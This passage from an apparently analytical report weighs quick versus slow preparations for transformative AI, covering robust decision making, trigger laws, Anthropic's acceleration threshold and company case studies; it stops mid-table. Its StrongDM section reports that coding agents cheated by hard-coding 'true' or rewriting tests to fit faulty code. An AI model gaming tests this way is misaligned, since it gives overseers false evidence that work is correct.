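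The same reasoning works for any slow project. If f is the chance that it will be finished too late to help, it beats a quick project when its value, if finished in time, is more than this many times as large:

1 / (1 − f)

To break even with a quick project, a slow one with a 20% chance of being late must do 1.25 times as much good if it arrives in time. The multiple rises to 2 for a 50% chance of being late and 5 for an 80% chance. Ord thinks that some slow projects would do 10 or even 100 times as much good as the quick alternative, which would easily make up for a 50% chance of being late. His examples include Giving What We Can, a group he co-founded in 2009 whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined. But his examples are success stories, and most books and new organisations have little influence, so a fair estimate has to average in the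 failures too.

Suppose, for illustration, that short, medium and long timelines have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. A quick project, such as a plan for handling an AI emergency, achieves 1 unit of good on any of these timelines. A slow project, such as training a new generation of specialists, achieves nothing on the short timeline, 3 units on the medium one and 6 on the long one.

| | Short (30%) | Medium (40%) | Long (30%) | Expected result |
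|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Slow project | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3.0 |

The slow project scores 3.0 and the quick project scores 1.0. If results on the short timeline count w times as much, the quick project scores 0.3w + 0.7, which reaches 3.0 when w is about 7.7. The differences in Forethought's table are far smaller than that, and they favour the medium timeline. A weight of 7.7 would be justified only if the short timeline were much easier to influence.

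The required weight falls quickly as the short timeline becomes more likely. In the next table, the medium and long timelines share the remaining probability in the same proportion as before.

| Chance of the short timeline | Expected result of the slow project | Weight at which the quick project draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 29.6 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 65% | 1.5 | 1.8 |

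The slow project still has the better expected result at a 65% probability, the top of Lifland and colleagues' range for white-collar work being automated before 2028. But at that probability, someone who thinks effort achieves twice as much on the short timeline should choose the quick project. So the two sides can disagree only slightly and still reach opposite conclusions. The 3 and the 6 matter just as much as the probabilities, and people who plan slow projects tend to be optimistic about them.

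### Why everyone should not make the same bet

If ten teams each made this calculation separately, using the 30% estimate, all ten would choose slow projects, and society would have nothing ready if the short timeline came true. The mistake is to assume that the tenth project of a kind is as useful as the first. One good emergency plan is very valuable, but a tenth would mostly repeat the other nine.

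Suppose instead that returns diminish, so that four times as much work on a given timeline is only twice as valuable. The value on each timeline is then the square root of the total units achieved there. With q quick teams and 10 − q slow ones, the expected value is:

0.3√q + 0.4√(30 − 2q) + 0.3√(60 − 5q)

| Quick teams out of ten | Expected value | If results on the short timeline count three times as much |
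|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

The best choice is now a mixture of quick and slow projects, with one team out of ten on a quick project if all results count equally, and about five if results on the short timeline count triple. Each team can still put all its effort into one project, but which kind it should choose depends on what the other teams choose. Once nine teams have chosen slow projects, the tenth does more good with a quick one.

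In the July interview, Ord recommended this kind of specialisation. Somebody should work on each plausible timeline, but no individual has to cover them all. People who can achieve something now should keep doing it, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't drop it because AI might arrive first. Benjamin Todd likewise told Qureshi that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, since a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage.

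Having each team divide its own time in the ideal proportions would be a poor substitute for having teams specialize. Ten people who each spend a few weeks a year on emergency planning will probably produce ten thin plans, and none of the ten will know the subject as well as one person who works on it full time. Slow projects suffer too, because a negotiator who keeps leaving to deal with something urgent never gains the other side's trust.

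Shares in today's leading AI companies are a sensible hedge against a short timeline because they should rise in value when money for emergency work is needed. But on longer timelines, those companies may lose their lead or crash. If every funder held the same shares, they could all run short of money at once, in the scenarios where Forethought expects money to be most useful.

People who react to the same news also end up making the same bet. Someone who followed expert opinion closely would have turned to quick projects in early 2025, back to slow ones that autumn and to quick ones again this year, without time to finish anything slow. Fear of regret also pushes people towards quick projects. Someone who has spent four years building an organisation when transformative AI arrives will feel foolish, but Ord points out that this doesn't make the decision wrong, given what they knew at the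 time. Large funders and governments can resist these pressures better than individuals, because they see many projects at once and can pay some people to keep going when the forecasts change.

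## Which preparations hold up whether AI spreads quickly or slowly?

A government can prepare without deciding whose forecast is right if it can find robust measures, which do acceptably well whether AI spreads quickly or slowly. Researchers at RAND developed a method for finding such measures for problems such as water supply and climate policy, where forecasts are also poor and decisions can't wait for them to improve.

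### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners usually predict the most likely future and then choose the plan that suits it. If the prediction is wrong, the plan may fail, and anyone who dislikes the plan can delay it by disputing the prediction. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe an alternative called robust decision making, which starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail. It has four steps:

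1. The people involved in the decision list their goals, the measures they could take and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and record how each plan does.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions that make a plan fail.
4. They compare the plans, add measures that might fix the weaknesses, and repeat the process until the group settles on one.

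In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in a fast-growing part of Southern California, planned to meet demand with 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change. RAND tested it against 200 sets of assumptions about the years to 2030, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate, counting the cost of shortages. The plan failed when less rain fell, less water soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

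RAND then tested the same plan with a check every five years. If the gap between projected supply and demand had grown past a set size, the agency would take corrective action. This alone reduced the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also started by expanding recycling and storing more water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Making every proposed improvement immediately would have removed almost all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

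The plan failed in 60% of the cases, but that doesn't necessarily mean it had a 60% chance of failing, because nobody knows how likely each case was.

Another RAND study shows how much a policy's estimated cost can depend on a single assumption. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government backs insurers against losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office expected the law to cost taxpayers money. They assumed that, without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover from nothing to everything, along with 16 other unknowns, and found that the law would save taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions.

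A plan for AI could use the same method, but it would need more frequent checks. Water shortages develop over decades, while most of the fast AI scenario could happen between two five-year reviews.

### Which automation policies did well in RAND's simulation

RAND has also applied the method to AI and the economy. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation against thousands of possible futures. The futures differ in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity, and how much production tasks depend on one another. Sytsma judged the packages by the growth of income and inequality, and by how often they reached a given goal.

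The model separates horizontal automation, which replaces human labour in new tasks, from vertical automation, which improves processes that are already automatic. In a warehouse where machines sort the parcels and people pack them, a packing robot is horizontal automation and a faster sorting machine is vertical. A tool that helps the packers work faster is augmentation, which is neither kind, so Sytsma's results don't directly support Mollick's call for policies that favour augmentation.

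All the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. One likely reason is that when tasks depend on one another, a better sorting machine makes packers' work more valuable, while a packing robot competes with the packers. Sytsma suggests that governments combine these incentives with moderate limits on horizontal automation, particularly if they want to keep growth at or above its historical rate while managing inequality.

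Whether to limit horizontal automation depends mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads by itself. People who expect AI to spread quickly disagree on both points with people who expect it to spread slowly, so the limits are less robust than the incentives. More ambitious goals also leave fewer choices. Several approaches produced moderate growth, but transformative growth required increasingly specific policies and technological conditions, even when more inequality was acceptable.

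The model barely covers many of the dangers that worry people most. A policy could do well on income and inequality and still make an engineered pandemic more likely. The results are also hard to apply, because a tax office would have to tell vertical from horizontal automation in a particular firm. Sytsma calls for research on how to measure the difference.

Even with good measurements, the distinction between vertical and horizontal automation is easier to apply to a sorting machine than to a general-purpose model. A coding agent that gets better at writing tests, a task it already does, may also become able to take over design work that people still do. A subsidy for vertical automation could then also fund horizontal automation.

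### Choosing the smallest regret

Suppose AI could spread quickly or slowly, and a government can wait, mount an all-out response now, or build capacity now and set triggers for doing more. A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts a response or a review. Under the third strategy, the government hires experts, sets up systems and drafts laws now, but brings in the expensive measures only if the trigger event occurs. This keeps some of its options open.

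The costs in the table are invented and include the measures and any harm they fail to prevent. A strategy's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest strategy in the same scenario.

| Strategy | Cost in the fast scenario | Cost in the slow scenario | Regret, fast | Regret, slow | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| All-out early response | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
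| Capacity with triggers | 45 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

Building capacity is never the best choice for someone who knows which scenario is coming. But it falls short of the best choice by at most 15 in any scenario, which gives it the smallest maximum regret of the options.

A government that is willing to estimate p, the chance of the fast scenario, can compare expected costs instead:

- waiting: 100p
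- all-out early response: 40 − 10p
- capacity with triggers: 10 + 35p

Capacity has the lowest expected cost when p, the chance of the fast scenario, is between about 15% and 67%. At 30%, for example, its expected cost is 20.5, compared with 30 for waiting and 37 for the all-out response. Someone who puts p at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% could therefore still agree on capacity.

A government could also reasonably choose the response with the lowest worst-case cost instead of the smallest regret. That would be the all-out response, which never costs more than 40, while building capacity can cost 45. The ranking by regret also depends on how much a late response can still achieve. If waiting for the trigger raised the cost of capacity in the fast scenario from 45 to 75, its largest regret would be 45, and the all-out response would rank first on regret too. Building capacity and waiting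 for a trigger therefore suits gradual job losses better than it suits the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### Matching responses to evidence

The right trigger depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues match three areas of policy to different kinds of evidence:

| Area | What should prompt a response | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | A model shows a dangerous capability in tests | Expert testers who have access to models before release |
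| Research, skills and infrastructure | Nothing; support continues whatever the forecasts say | Steady funding |
| Jobs and incomes | Measured changes in employment, wages and productivity | Money and systems for benefits and retraining |

A test result alone doesn't show how dangerous a model is. A model that finds security flaws helps both attackers and the people who fix the flaws, so governments also have to judge which side gains more. Research support should be steady because it takes years to train scientists and build computing centres.

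The approach to jobs is the least robust of the three. Sarma and colleagues admit that it assumes disruption will take years, giving governments time to see it and respond. If AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, retraining might not help, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. A system that can quickly pay people who have lost income would be useful whether disruption came quickly or slowly. It would also make waiting for evidence safer, because the government could respond within weeks.

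Triggers for government action should cover hours and earnings as well as the unemployment rate. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes one possible economic future in which underemployment, contract work and unstable incomes spread, but headline unemployment doesn't rise enough to prompt a response.

Job losses alone wouldn't show which view of AI is right either. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper on AI and jobs describes an "excited" camp, which expects productivity gains to create many new jobs, and an "alarmed" camp, which expects AI to replace some workers' tasks from end to end. Layoffs in a given year could fit both views, so a government would also have to track how many new jobs appear and whether people who lose their jobs can get the new ones.

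### What the two camps agree on

People who disagree about the future of AI can still favour the same measures. In 2025, three of the people behind *AI 2027* and the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop where members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

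Both groups support the following measures:

- more research on alignment, which means training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations, along with safeguards that work even if alignment fails
- no autonomous control by current AI over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres
- transparency rules for frontier developers, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers
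- technical experts in government who can follow what AI can do and how it spreads
- the spread of AI through the economy in general, partly because people learn from using it
- a watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret

Some of the essay's forecasts already look too cautious. It predicted that in early 2029, AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That has turned out wrong for mathematics, where AI now "regularly makes impressive breakthroughs", according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The essay also predicted that before AI could do virtually everything people do, it would speed up AI research, but not dramatically. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, makes that forecast doubtful.

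Their forecast that AI might outscore the best human experts on nearly all leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 is on course. Scores were rising quickly even on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation, by February 2026, when the best system scored roughly 85%.

The forecast that the world will look much the same in early 2029 has held up so far, since most firms still use AI lightly. But the *AI 2027* team may no longer believe all of it. When Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote the essay containing that forecast, their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. The team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies slow down. That is a narrower milestone, but on the team's view of how AI develops, the broader one should follow fairly soon.

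The measures both groups support have held up better than the forecasts they shared, because the measures don't depend on those forecasts. Government experts are useful for detecting a sudden jump in capability and for finding out why hospitals can't get a diagnostic tool to work. But the groups agree only on general aims, and the essay doesn't specify how much any of them should cost. An independent audit could mean a week of interviews or six months inside a company, so the two groups might disagree again once someone proposed a budget.

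The shared measures may also not be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage much of the risk from AI even if alignment remains unsolved. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. On that view, the whole list is worth supporting but would not keep people safe in the fastest scenarios without a solution to alignment.

### Whether people act when a trigger is met

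Capacity with triggers did well in the regret table partly because the government always acted when the event occurred. If the government instead does nothing in the fast scenario, it pays 10 for capacity it never uses and suffers the full harm of 100.

| Chance that the government fails to act | Average cost of capacity in the fast scenario | Chance of the fast scenario at which capacity is the cheapest strategy |
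|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 15% to 67% |
| 30% | 64.5 | 22% to 47% |
| 50% | 77.5 | 31% to 39% |
| 60% | 84 | never |

The case for building capacity and waiting therefore depends on whether people will keep their promise to act. A legislature can make this more likely by passing the law in advance, as a law professor at Penn State proposes in the Financial Times' *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*. Congress could, for example, pass a law now that automatically raises unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if job losses reach a set level. The amounts could rise gradually with the losses, and courts would settle disputes about whether losses had reached that level.

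American states have used trigger laws for Medicaid, rent control and abortion. Thirteen states had abortion bans that would take effect if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, as it did in June 2022. These laws show that a trigger can start a major change without another vote, although judges temporarily blocked several of the bans. The condition for the bans was unusually clear because the court's ruling was public.

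Job losses from AI are much harder to identify. Statistics show that people have lost work but seldom why, so an ordinary recession could trigger a law meant for AI job losses. It is therefore safer to automate responses that make sense whatever the cause, such as unemployment benefits, which people need however they lost their jobs. An automatic tax on AI would punish the wrong companies if the real cause was high interest rates.

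Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should commit to automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think useful thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people argue about what an event means when it happens, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They would rather have thresholds trigger a reassessment. For example, if AI automated more than half of AI research, governments should revise any plan that assumes slow progress.

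Their history is weaker evidence than it looks. Hardly anyone had promised to act when AI passed a bar exam, so the lack of response is unsurprising. A better test is a case in which someone chose both the event and the response beforehand, and Anthropic recently provided one.

### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its voluntary safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Zinner (2026) explains the threshold in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic's AI must be improving at least twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to produce even more acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting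 such a doubling. It based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models.

Acting on expectations avoids a serious delay, because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic has admitted to investors that it did not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

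The measurements are also too imprecise to show exactly when the pace of progress has doubled. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed that threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. With a margin of error this large, a company that insists on proof of a doubling may still be waiting for it long after the doubling has happened.

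The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also stopped METR from publishing forecasts for future models. A company can use the same kind of private judgment to decide that a threshold hasn't been met.

In response, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, do more research on security and alignment, and publish its findings with outside review. These precautions are sensible but modest, and none requires it to slow down. Anthropic also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. It may yet do more, since it is still assessing what meeting the threshold implies and less than four weeks have passed.

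Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development if it didn't have those safeguards in place, but dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". This supports the RAND researchers' caution better than their own examples do, because a company had agreed to a costly response and withdrew it before the event that would have triggered it.

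### What makes a trigger work

Anthropic gave up its promise partly because of competition, so a costly response is more likely to survive if it binds competitors too. Common thresholds would also help companies trust one another. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much was needed, or how bad the disaster would be, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. A clear but slightly arbitrary threshold may therefore work better than a more accurate one that everybody interprets differently.

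Someone other than the company should judge whether the event has occurred. METR currently comes close to filling this role. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. But METR sees only what a company agrees to show it, and Anthropic could redact its findings.

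Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. If every frontier developer published the same figures and outsiders checked them, governments could use them to set a trigger for action.

Organizations also need to know who will do what in an emergency. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for specific emergencies. Each plan would give the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it did nothing when its own threshold was met. Without some penalty like this, an organization would lose nothing by filing a plan and then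 ignoring it.

How sensitive the trigger should be depends on which mistake is worse. In the invented example, failing to act in the fast scenario adds 65 to the cost, while a false alarm that sets off the all-out response in the slow scenario adds 40. At a 30% chance of the fast scenario, cutting missed alarms by one percentage point justifies a rise in false alarms of at most about 0.7 points. At 50%, it justifies a rise of about 1.6 points. People who think fast change is likely should therefore accept a more sensitive trigger. But Mengesha points out that false alarms also damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it. A small first response, such as a compulsory review within 30 days, makes a false alarm much less damaging.

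Companies have good commercial reasons to resist fixed triggers, which limit what managers can do under pressure, while vague ones leave room to bargain with regulators. A binding trigger will therefore probably have to come from a legislature, and passing one should be easier while the triggering event still seems distant and few people know what they would lose. The legislature could later repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public, whereas a company can just revise its own policy.

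## What can businesses do now that would change the outcome?

A company can decide how its staff use AI without waiting for legislation. Its managers choose whether AI replaces people in a task or helps them with it, which jobs to redesign, and whether to keep hiring beginners. They also decide who checks what AI produces, whether staff share in the savings, and how far the firm depends on one supplier. A firm that buys licences and leaves the rest to its departments still makes these choices, but without thinking about them.

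### What happened when researchers tested AI at work

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, including Mollick, describes the best-known early experiment, which took place at the Boston Consulting Group in 2023. The researchers gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants and no AI to the others. On 18 typical tasks, such as thinking up ideas for a new shoe, the consultants with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and got quality scores about 40% higher. The researchers also set a business problem they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI, and those who had a short lesson in using GPT-4 did worst. Today's models would probably solve that problem, but people can still accept a plausible wrong answer from AI.

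Many of the same researchers ran a larger test at Procter & Gamble for *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025). In one-day workshops, 776 professionals developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Pairs with AI were hardly better on average than individuals with AI, but were more likely to produce an idea in the top tenth. A manager could use these results to justify either halving the teams or keeping the pairs to get more outstanding ideas. Which is more profitable depends on how much an outstanding idea is worth to the firm.

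In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks done by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both results have margins of error wide enough to include no effect. The true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to keep enthusiastic AI users in the trial.

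People report much bigger gains when asked directly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI had tripled their speed. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Part of the difference comes from less important work that AI has made quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for data a researcher could have read in a table. Even the lower figures may be too high, because METR's own staff, who know how badly the developers in the first trial misjudged themselves, reported the smallest gains.

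The difference between speed and value matters when a firm decides how many people it needs. If a team says it works three times as fast with AI, a manager might keep only a third of it. But if each person's work is worth only 1.4 times as much as before, the remaining third will produce less than half the value that the full team produced without AI.

### Why buying the tools is not enough

Staff can change some habits on their own, but others need the whole firm to change. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues followed 7,137 office workers for six months after giving a random half of them an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. The tool cut users' email time by an average of more than an hour a week but didn't change their time in meetings. Workers can answer email faster without permission, but they need the agreement of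 everyone who attends to drop a meeting.

Programming teams run into the bottlenecks that Amdahl's law describes. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* identifies these as requirements, review and testing. Suppose programmers send ten changes a day to reviewers who can handle twelve. With AI, the programmers send eighteen, so the queue grows by six a day and passes 100 within a month. More coding tools would make the queue longer. The firm needs more reviewers, better automatic checks or fewer changes.

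The subscription is often the cheapest part of adopting AI. A licence at $30 a month costs $360 a year. If an employee who costs the firm $50 an hour spends two hours a week for twelve weeks learning to use it on real work, that time costs $1,200. The firm may also have to clean up its records and redesign the job. These hidden investments are behind the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips before it rises.

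DHL, the delivery company, made some of this investment. IMD's *The AI reskilling paradox* (2025) says its telephone voicebot often missed "Ja", German for "yes", until the team fixed it. The bot now handles about a million calls a month and resolves half of them without a person. DHL's works councils, which represent employees, took six months to agree on guidelines for AI, and the company built a closed internal system where staff could safely try several models. IMD chose DHL as a success story, so the case is better evidence of how much preparation AI takes than of how often that preparation succeeds.

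### How StrongDM replaced human review

No person writes or reviews code in StrongDM's software factory, but it took a great deal of other work to make the factory function. Justin McCarthy, the team's co-founder, describes its development in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). At first the agents cheated. An agent asked to make a program pass a narrow test might write code that always returned "true", or rewrite the test to fit faulty code.

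The team therefore wrote scenarios, descriptions of what a customer would try to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code. The team uses an AI model to judge what fraction of the attempts would satisfy the customer. The agents work with copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs that behave like the real ones, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading a real service or breaking anything.

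McCarthy gives no defect rates, so nobody can compare the method with ordinary review. Testing on this scale is good at finding common faults but much worse at finding rare ones. Even if 3,000 realistic scenarios all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) stresses that StrongDM sells software that controls access to companies' systems. An attacker will look for the case that no scenario covers. The AI judge may also share a blind spot with the AI that wrote the code.

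Few firms could justify the cost either, since $1,000 of AI a day for each engineer comes to $250,000 a year over 250 working days. But a firm that keeps human reviewers can use the scenarios to catch routine faults, which leaves the reviewers more time for unusual ones.

### Whether AI explains Block's layoffs

On 26 February 2026, Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced it would cut about 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools allowed smaller teams to do the work. Block's share price rose by roughly a fifth.

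Many people doubted the explanation. Mollick thinks AI was probably just a cover for the layoffs. Block's workforce had more than tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, according to The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI*, and Dorsey admitted to hiring too many people and building separate organisations for Square and Cash App. The company had also capped its headcount in November 2023, long before it gave AI any credit.

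Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told sceptics to "look at the data". In *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), she says gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and should reach about $2 million in 2026. Most of the last increase comes from cutting jobs. Block expected gross profit to grow by 18%, which would bring the figure to $1.18 million with the same workforce. With 40% fewer employees, it comes to $1.97 million. Any company that cut that many jobs and kept growing would show a similar jump, whether AI had replaced the staff or the company had never needed them.

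The earlier figures don't settle it either. Block had used goose, its in-house AI agent, for only about eighteen months by March 2026, so much of the improvement in 2024 must have had other causes. Ahuja also cites a 40% productivity gain per engineer since September. If that is right, Block could do the same engineering with 29% fewer engineers, but that falls well short of explaining a 40% cut across the whole company.

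Block has done well since the cuts. Gross profit in the third quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier, and adjusted operating income rose 92%, though 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. The company evidently could manage without many of the people it dismissed, but that would be true whether AI had made them unnecessary or Block was simply overstaffed. In August, Dorsey said that other businesses could copy the strategy (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026). But if Block was simply overstaffed, a leaner firm that cuts 40% of its jobs will lose people it needs.

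### The argument for augmentation

Erik Brynjolfsson made the general case against building machines that imitate workers in *The Turing Trap* (2022). A machine that does what a worker does makes the worker easier to replace, so income and bargaining power go to whoever owns the machine. People who lose economic power also tend to lose the political power they would need to change the arrangement, which is why Brynjolfsson calls it a trap. A machine that helps people do something new leaves them indispensable and may also create more wealth. Automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks more free time and plenty of the goods they already made, such as pottery, but not later inventions such as vaccines.

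*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) compares two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through each step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do the job. The other helps a trained mechanic interpret test results, recommends further checks and offers practice on realistic faults. Both could keep planes flying, but only the second makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

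Whether a tool helps workers or controls them sometimes depends entirely on how an employer uses it. One assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest gives advice on stains and confirms that a job is finished. Amazon uses an app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the underlying technology is much the same, and say they don't know which use is more profitable. A company could turn the cleaners' assistant into a surveillance system without buying anything new.

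In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Joshua Gans objects that nobody can reliably tell which technologies are pro-worker. He points out that a tool giving more people a valuable skill makes that skill less scarce, which may lower the pay of those who already had it. Universal education did this to people who could already read. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that only technology that creates new tasks for people is clearly good for workers. Gans's objection is a stronger argument against subsidizing "pro-worker AI" than against a manager's judgment about one job, because the manager can watch what happens and change course.

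Augmentation doesn't always save jobs. Suppose 50 accountants prepare 5,000 tax returns a year, and AI lets each of them prepare 125 instead of 100. The firm can do the same work with 40 people. To keep all 50 busy, it has to sell 6,250 returns or add another service, such as advice during the year. A firm that wants augmentation to protect jobs therefore needs both a better tool and a plan for more or better work.

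Staff don't automatically share the gains either. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their pay records. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time, and only 3% to 7% of that gain showed up in their pay. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker. Firms also have a practical reason to share the gains, because they need employees to show them which parts of their work AI could do. As Acemoglu and colleagues note, few people would willingly train an apprentice who was going to replace them. A bonus, or a promise that nobody will lose their job because of a suggestion they made, gives staff a reason to be open.

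### Whether competition leaves firms a choice

Managers may prefer augmentation but feel they can't afford it. If a rival replaces half its claims handlers and cuts its prices, a firm that keeps all of its handlers may lose customers. Investors also reward job cuts, as Block's share price showed. MIT Sloan observes that companies often use AI to do existing tasks faster, more cheaply or with fewer people.

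US taxes add to the pressure to automate. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective US tax rate was at least 25% on labour but only about 5% on software and equipment. If these rates worked as simple surcharges, a worker paid $80,000 would cost the firm $100,000, and software priced at $90,000 would cost it $94,500. The firm would save $5,500 by automating, even though the software costs $10,000 more than the worker before tax.

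Some of the pressure to automate comes from owners and managers rather than from competitors. Suppose a firm's skilled staff produce $10 million of value and are so hard to replace that they earn $6 million, leaving a profit of $4 million. An automated system produces only $9 million but costs $4.5 million to run. The firm produces less with the system, but its profit rises by half a million dollars. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms aim automation at work where employees earn more than they could elsewhere. Such a firm can choose not to automate, but its owners gain if it does.

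Mollick told Mills that most chief executives he talks to know they don't want pure automation, because a company doesn't build a competitive advantage by firing everyone. What executives tell a professor is weak evidence of what they will do, but the reasoning is sound up to a point. Rivals can buy the same models, so competition will soon turn any saving that comes only from the model into lower prices. A lasting advantage has to come from something rivals can't buy, such as staff who know the customers and have learned to use AI well. Still, a firm may have to match its rivals' costs to survive.

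Some firms can keep people and still benefit from AI. An engineering consultancy can offer better designs, and a hospital with a long waiting list can use the time AI saves to treat more patients. Acemoglu and colleagues are hopeful about health care and education for a similar reason, and because governments pay for much of both. A company that wins contracts to process standard forms by bidding lowest has little room to do the same, because its clients won't pay for more judgment.

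Their argument is weaker if AI improves quickly. They wrote in February that AI would usually do better as a collaborator than as a replacement, because an automatic system has to be almost flawless and an adviser doesn't. That is still a good reason to be cautious about automating surgery. But AI agents have since taken over a growing share of programming tasks, so a firm shouldn't assume that a job that needs a person this year will still need one in 2029.

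### Which decisions are hard to undo

IMD recommends labelling each AI decision as a two-way door, which a firm can reverse, or a one-way door, which it can't. Managers can then make reversible decisions quickly and hold long meetings only for irreversible ones. The times in this table are rough guesses for a medium-sized firm.

| Decision | What it takes to go back | Time |
|---|---|---|
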